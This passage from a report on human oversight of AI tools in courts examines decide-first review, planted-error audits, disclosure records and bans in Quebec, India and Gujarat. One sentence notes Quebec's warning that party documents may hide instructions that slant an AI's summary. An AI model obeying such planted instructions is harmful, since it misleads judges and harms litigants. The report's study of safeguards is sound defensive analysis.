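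Opinions may also have changed since the earlier studies. The 2022 paper used answers from 2020 and 2021, before most people had tried a chatbot. Familiarity with chatbots could make people more comfortable with AI judges, or more aware that AI can give wrong answers that sound certain.

None of the experiments measured whether anyone obeyed a ruling, paid a debt or decided to appeal. The evidence linking fairness ratings to behavior comes from older research on procedural justice, mostly about human decision-makers. A court could test this link for AI by randomly varying the amount of human review, telling losing parties exactly how the tool and the judge had contributed to the decision, and comparing how many complied and how many appealed.

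## Review procedures meant to reduce deference, and the evidence for them

A court can try to reduce deference by controlling what reviewers see and when, requiring them to give reasons, testing whether they catch mistakes, or keeping AI away from tasks where review is unreliable. Few of these measures have been tested on judges, so the case for them rests largely on laboratory experiments and on theories of why people defer.

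### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers can record a decision before the software shows its output, so the output can't anchor their first judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this.

In the first, 150 people in Spain read three short criminal cases. Each had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. People in one group saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment of high, medium or low with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The table shows how many people were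 right in the case where the AI was wrong:

| Response | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the rating off the screen | 66.2% (49 of 74) | 36.8% (28 of 76) |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% (32 of 74) | 34.2% (26 of 76) |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged the defendant much more accurately. But once they saw it, they lost most of that advantage, and the remaining gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance.

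Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's answer. Since at least 17 abandoned a right answer, at least seven of those 17 must have moved to "medium". A court that counted only switches to the AI's answer would miss this harm.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI's rating to guilt, people who judged before seeing the rating gave an average of 18, and people who had already seen it gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI's rating to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. But after both groups had seen the ratings, about 30 percent of each were right in all three cases the AI got wrong.

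Deciding first therefore protected people's first judgment but not their final one. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide, the AI should only warn of possible errors, and an outside auditor or committee should settle disagreements. This could take a lot of staff time. If staff and software disagreed on a tenth of the 30,000 default judgment requests that the Los Angeles court may receive in a year, and settling each disagreement took ten minutes, the court would need 500 more hours of staff time. The procedure would also miss any case in which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

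Agudo and colleagues describe a more encouraging 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then answered again. One possible reason for the different result is that Green and Chen measured accuracy across all cases, including those where the algorithm was right. Deciding first might help people use good advice but not protect them from bad advice.

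The participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiments were members of the public, and the evidence in each case pointed only one way. Judges weigh conflicting evidence and have to defend their decisions, which might make them harder to sway or might make a wrong rating more influential. Participants who saw the AI's rating first had also just responded to it, so some may have repeated that response to stay consistent.

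Even if deciding first doesn't change final decisions, it lets a court measure deference. With a record of the judge's first view, the AI's output and the final decision, an auditor can see how much the judge's view changed and, where the right answer is known, whether it improved. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which Quebec's courts adopted in August 2026, include an optional checklist on which judges confirm that they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. The drawback is that deciding first and then consulting the AI always takes longer than deciding alone.

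### Making reviewers stop and think

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as deciding before seeing the AI's advice. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Agudo and colleagues summarize, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who answered before seeing its advice did better and followed it less often than those who saw the advice first. Both groups still showed some automation bias.

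A court could also delay the "accept" button for, say, 30 seconds. This is easy to build, but it helps only if the reviewer uses the time to check the output, and a clerk with a heavy caseload could spend it on another file.

The effect of requiring reviewers to give reasons depends on which decisions need them. If only overrides need reasons, agreeing is easier. Catalonia's prisons have a similar rule for RisCanvi, a tool they use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. An official who changes its risk level needs a second person's approval, which gives a hurried official a reason to agree with the tool. Officials disagree with it in only 3.2 percent of cases, even though only 18 percent of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer too much, since the tool may usually be right about the other inmates.

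A court could remove that incentive by requiring a short reason for every decision, including agreement. At one minute each, this would take 500 hours a year for the Los Angeles court's 30,000 requests. But reviewers might soon paste the same sentence into every file. A stricter rule would require them to name a fact from the file that the AI output did not mention.

Requiring judges to write reasons for agreeing with a risk score could also increase their deference to it. If anchoring works through selective recall, as one theory holds, a high score makes a judge more likely to recall facts that support it. Writing those facts down to justify agreeing may then make the judge feel more certain. Arguing for the opposite result should work better, because it makes the judge look for facts that the score made harder to recall.

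A language model could write the opposing argument in seconds, but that would undo part of the benefit. If the model's search missed the text message in which a landlord agreed to accept half the rent, its argument for the tenant will leave the message out too. A judge who has to search the file for the tenant's best evidence might find the message.

### Explanations and links to sources

Having the tool explain its recommendations may not help reviewers. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. One reason may be that a tool can often explain a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one.

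Suppose a tool is right 90 percent of the time, and its explanations sound convincing for 90 percent of its right answers and 85 percent of its wrong ones. Before a reviewer reads the explanation, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. A convincing explanation raises the odds to only about 9.5 to 1 (9 × 0.90 ÷ 0.85), which means the probability rises from 90 to 90.5 percent. A reviewer who feels much more confident after reading it is making a mistake.

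Suppose the tool links each answer to a page, and the linked page supports 95 percent of the right answers but only 20 percent of the wrong ones. If the reviewer opens the page and it supports the answer, the chance that the answer is right rises to about 98 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 36 percent, and the reviewer knows to look further. This may partly explain why reviewers did well with source citations in the Los Angeles trial. Links are much less useful when a tool's typical error is to overlook a second page that contradicts the first, because the linked page will then support most of the wrong answers too.

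*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a particular output. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict the outcome of a case but explains only how it works in general. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model, sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives reasons for each result.

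INACIA's explanations look more useful to a reviewer, but Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that an explanation of a particular output may be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the system reached its answer. An unfaithful reason can still be a good legal argument, and a judge can assess it as one, but it is misleading if the judge treats it as evidence of what the system took into account.

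Links in an AI summary can't lead readers to something the summary left out. The High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, therefore requires officers to read the original document before acting on an AI summary, according to the copy of its 2026 policy published by TaxGuru. This addresses omissions but loses most of the time a summary could save.

### Showing recommendations only where they help

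An AI tool's recommendations may improve judges' decisions in some kinds of cases and worsen them in others. If a court has randomly assigned whether judges see them, it can compare the results for each kind of case and show the recommendations only where they helped.

Here is an invented trial with 1,000 bail cases, in which the judge saw the recommendation in half of the cases of each kind:

| | Serious warning signs (400 cases) | All other cases (600 cases) |
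|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 20% without advice, 15% with | 15% without advice, 17% with |
| Released, not arrested again | 50% without advice, 52% with | 60% without advice, 59% with |
| Change in the error rate | −7 points | +3 points |

In the 40% of cases with serious warning signs, mistaken releases fell by 5 points and needless demands for bail fell by 2 points, so the error rate fell by 7 points. In the other 60%, both kinds of mistake became more common, and the error rate rose by 3 points. Showing the advice in every case would cut the overall error rate by 1 point (0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3), but showing it only in the cases with warning signs would cut it by 2.8 points (0.4 × 7).

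However, small groups give unreliable results. With 200 cases on each side of the comparison, the 7-point improvement has a margin of error of about 15 points. If a court splits its cases into many groups and picks the ones that did best, it will mostly pick groups that did well by chance.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the Dane County researchers reduced this danger by considering only simple rules. As a defendant's scores rose, a rule could switch at most once between hiding the recommendation and showing it. The best rule showed the judge the recommendation only for some of the highest-risk defendants and lowered the estimated error rate by about one percentage point.

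The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the tool. They cautiously assumed the worst result for the tool that was consistent with the data. The best rule for when to follow it lowered the error rate by only 0.4 points. These gains are so small that a court should test either rule on new cases before adopting it.

Withholding advice might also affect judges in ways that the trial could not measure. In the trial, whether the judge received a printout depended only on the case number, so a missing printout gave no information about the defendant. If the court showed printouts only for high-risk defendants, the judge would soon learn to infer a defendant's risk from whether there was a printout. Something similar may have happened in Virginia, where judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a reason to be stricter.

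### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A court can plant errors to test whether these procedures help reviewers catch them. An auditor takes AI outputs with known right answers, changes some to make them wrong, and counts how many of those errors the reviewers catch. According to Agudo and colleagues, audits usually focus on the algorithm's technical performance rather than on how people use it.

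Suppose reviewers catch 62 of 100 planted errors. The 95 percent confidence interval is approximately

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) = 0.62 ± 0.095

so the true catch rate is probably between 52 and 72 percent. If the tool makes 500 errors a year and reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, about 190 will get through, or anywhere from 140 to 240. That is precise enough to show that review is far from reliable, but not to rank individual clerks. A clerk who caught 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate of anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

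The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. Suppose 50 of the 100 planted errors were wrong dates or amounts, of which reviewers caught 45, and 50 were missing documents, of which they caught 17. If four-fifths of the tool's real errors were missing documents, reviewers would catch only about 45 percent of real errors (0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 90), not 62 percent. Auditors should therefore plant errors like those the tool has made and report the results for each type separately. They should also count how many correct outputs reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

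Planting errors in live cases is hard to justify. An auditor could keep a list of the planted errors and correct any that the reviewer missed before the decision took effect, but a late correction might keep a defendant in jail for an extra night. The judge would also have seen false information about a real person. Agudo and colleagues' participants became less accurate after seeing wrong advice, even though few adopted it, so removing the planted error afterwards might not undo its effect.

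Closed cases avoid this problem. The auditor can mix old files into a clerk's normal queue, and the clerk's answers on them have no legal effect. Clerks should know that the court does this but not which files are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful with every file, but it could also make them reject correct AI outputs more often. Old files can't be mixed into live bail hearings, because the judge meets the defendant. A court would have to test judges in a separate exercise with old records, and they may be more careful there than in their daily work.

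India may soon have a formal setting for such tests. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, published for comment in June 2026, would let courts try out an AI system in isolation from their working systems. The criteria for these trials include accuracy, fairness and explainability, but not how often reviewers catch the system's errors.

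Courts have so far tended to ask judges what they think of an AI tool. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) evaluates an experiment in which 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants between December 2025 and March 2026. The judges had to verify everything the assistants produced. In the final survey, which 19 judges answered, 89 percent called the assistants' limitations understandable and manageable. The court also recorded how often judges used the assistants, and it tested the assistants' answers with 90 questions. None of this measured whether the judges noticed wrong answers.

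### Telling the parties and keeping a record

A court can also show the parties the AI output, as the AI arbitrator does with its summaries, so that they can point out mistakes before the judge rules. This adds reviewers with little extra work for the court, though it helps less when a party has no lawyer.

European law gives litigants some claim to this information. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that the right to a fair trial includes a reasoned judgment and access to the relevant documents the court holds. But no court has yet ruled on what this means for AI tools that assist judges. The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers systems that help judges research facts and law, and it lets people affected by a decision ask for a meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it.

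An explanation of the system's role may not be enough for an appeal. "The judge used AI to help prepare a draft" doesn't tell the losing party whether the draft proposed the result or left out evidence. A more useful record would contain:

- the name and version of the model, the judge's instructions and the documents it received;
- the output as the judge first saw it;
- any view that the judge recorded beforehand;
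- the final decision, with the changes marked.

With such a record, an appeal court could compare the AI's draft with the judgment, as Canadian courts can compare a judgment with one side's written arguments when they suspect copying. An unchanged draft would not prove that the judge failed to think, since the draft may have been right. But if the judge had first written down the opposite view and then signed the AI's version without explaining the change, the losing party would have a strong argument on appeal.

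The main objection is that judges need to deliberate in private. Notes and early drafts are normally confidential, and judges might stop writing down doubts if a party could later quote them. A reasonable compromise would be to tell both sides how the judge used AI, seal the full record, and let an appeal court open it if a party raises a serious question about the judge's independence.

Quebec's court guidelines don't require judges to disclose their use of AI, but an optional checklist has them consider whether a "hypothetical disclosure" of it would harm public confidence. India's draft would ban undisclosed AI systems in any process that may materially affect a person's rights or liberty. Gujarat's policy requires assistants to tell the judge when they have used AI. This is a simple way to deal with a problem found in the survey of US federal judges, some of whom did not know whether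 their staff used AI.

### Barring AI from some tasks

A court that doubts its reviewers can keep AI out of the tasks where their mistakes would matter most. Quebec has chosen this approach. The courts' announcement, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026), calls the guidelines recommendations, though some of the wording is firmer. A judge "must not" use AI if doing so would have the purpose or effect of determining the outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting disputed facts or formulating reasons.

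The official text is stricter than Lee's summary suggests. Judges may have AI correct or translate text they have written, except draft judgments. They also should not give an AI tool their notes on a current case. The guidelines warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions that influence the AI's response. A judge who reads such a document on paper might not see the instructions, and would have no reason to suspect that the AI's summary was slanted.

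The guidelines' weak point is that they let a judge use AI to produce a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony or a document, provided that it only reports what someone said or wrote and doesn't select what is relevant. But every summary leaves something out, and leaving something out means treating it as unimportant. The summary that omits the landlord's text message could be accurate in every sentence and look descriptive. The guidelines do require judges to check AI-generated content against the source, and they acknowledge that this may cancel out the time saved.

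India's draft rules would ban risk scores for any purpose in court, including bail, even with human review, and no authority could make an exception. The draft allows AI output on how to decide a case or sentence a defendant, as long as a human reviews it and the court treats it as advice. It also includes a presumption in favor of adopting AI, so a court that refuses a tool has to give written reasons. In November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft.

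This choice fits the evidence poorly. Researchers have tested risk scores with real judges, and in Utah the judges made fewer mistakes with them, at least if the two kinds of error count equally. Much less is known about how AI advice on sentencing or the merits of a case affects judges. Some reasons to ban risk scores don't depend on accuracy, such as the view that courts should not hold other people's behavior against a defendant. But if the worry is deference, a persuasive draft is probably more dangerous than a risk score from 1 to 6.

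Some Indian high courts have gone further. On April 4, the Gujarat High Court unveiled a policy that prohibits using AI to compose a judgment "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge", according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026). Under this rule, review cannot make an AI draft acceptable. The policy also bans AI summaries of testimony, but it lets a judge ask AI for an outline of a judgment if the judge reviews and fully rewrites it. An outline determines which issues the judge considers and in what order, so it could influence the result even if the judge writes every sentence. The Punjab and Haryana High Court has told its judges not to use AI even for legal research, News Arena India reports.

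### Enforcing bans and verification rules

A ban on drafting is easier to define than a duty to verify, but both are hard to enforce if judges use their own accounts with commercial products. Gujarat's policy provides for personal liability and disciplinary sanctions, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*. Someone still has to discover the breach, which usually leaves no visible sign other than an invented citation.

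Appeals are a partial remedy. Alternative Law Forum quotes India's Supreme Court as holding that a decision based on fake, hallucinated material "is no decision at all". This holding gives the losing party a remedy without having to show what the judge was thinking. However, it covers only fabricated material, not a draft that omits real evidence.

A court could enforce a ban more effectively by providing its own tool and limiting what the tool does. In the Quebec pilot, the designers set most of the assistants to produce only one kind of response, such as a legal citation. The writing assistant and the translator had broader instructions because writing and translation don't fit a single format. The writing assistant was therefore one of the hardest to restrict, and it was also the most popular, with 479 sessions. Several judges in the court had been using products like ChatGPT on their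 own before the pilot, and a strict ban could make that use hard to see again.

Enforcing verification is harder because checking is partly a mental act. Software can record whether a judge opened the source page and for how long, but not whether the judge read it carefully. Planted errors come closer to measuring how carefully reviewers check. A court that allows AI drafts could require regular audits of this kind on closed cases and suspend a type of draft if reviewers caught too few errors. India's draft rules are weaker. They require "reasonable care" to verify AI output, but let the responsible officer skip verification if the officer records the reasons in writing.

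Whether a ban or a verification rule leads to fewer wrong decisions depends on how often judges err without AI. Suppose AI drafts are wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and judges catch 62 percent of those errors without introducing errors into correct drafts. They would issue 19 wrong rulings. A ban would do better only if the same judges made fewer than 19 mistakes in those cases without AI. For most kinds of judgment, courts do not know how many mistakes judges make without AI, and they often have no agreed answer to measure mistakes against. For checklist tasks, an auditor can usually establish the answer from the file, so a court could measure the judges' error rate before choosing a rule.
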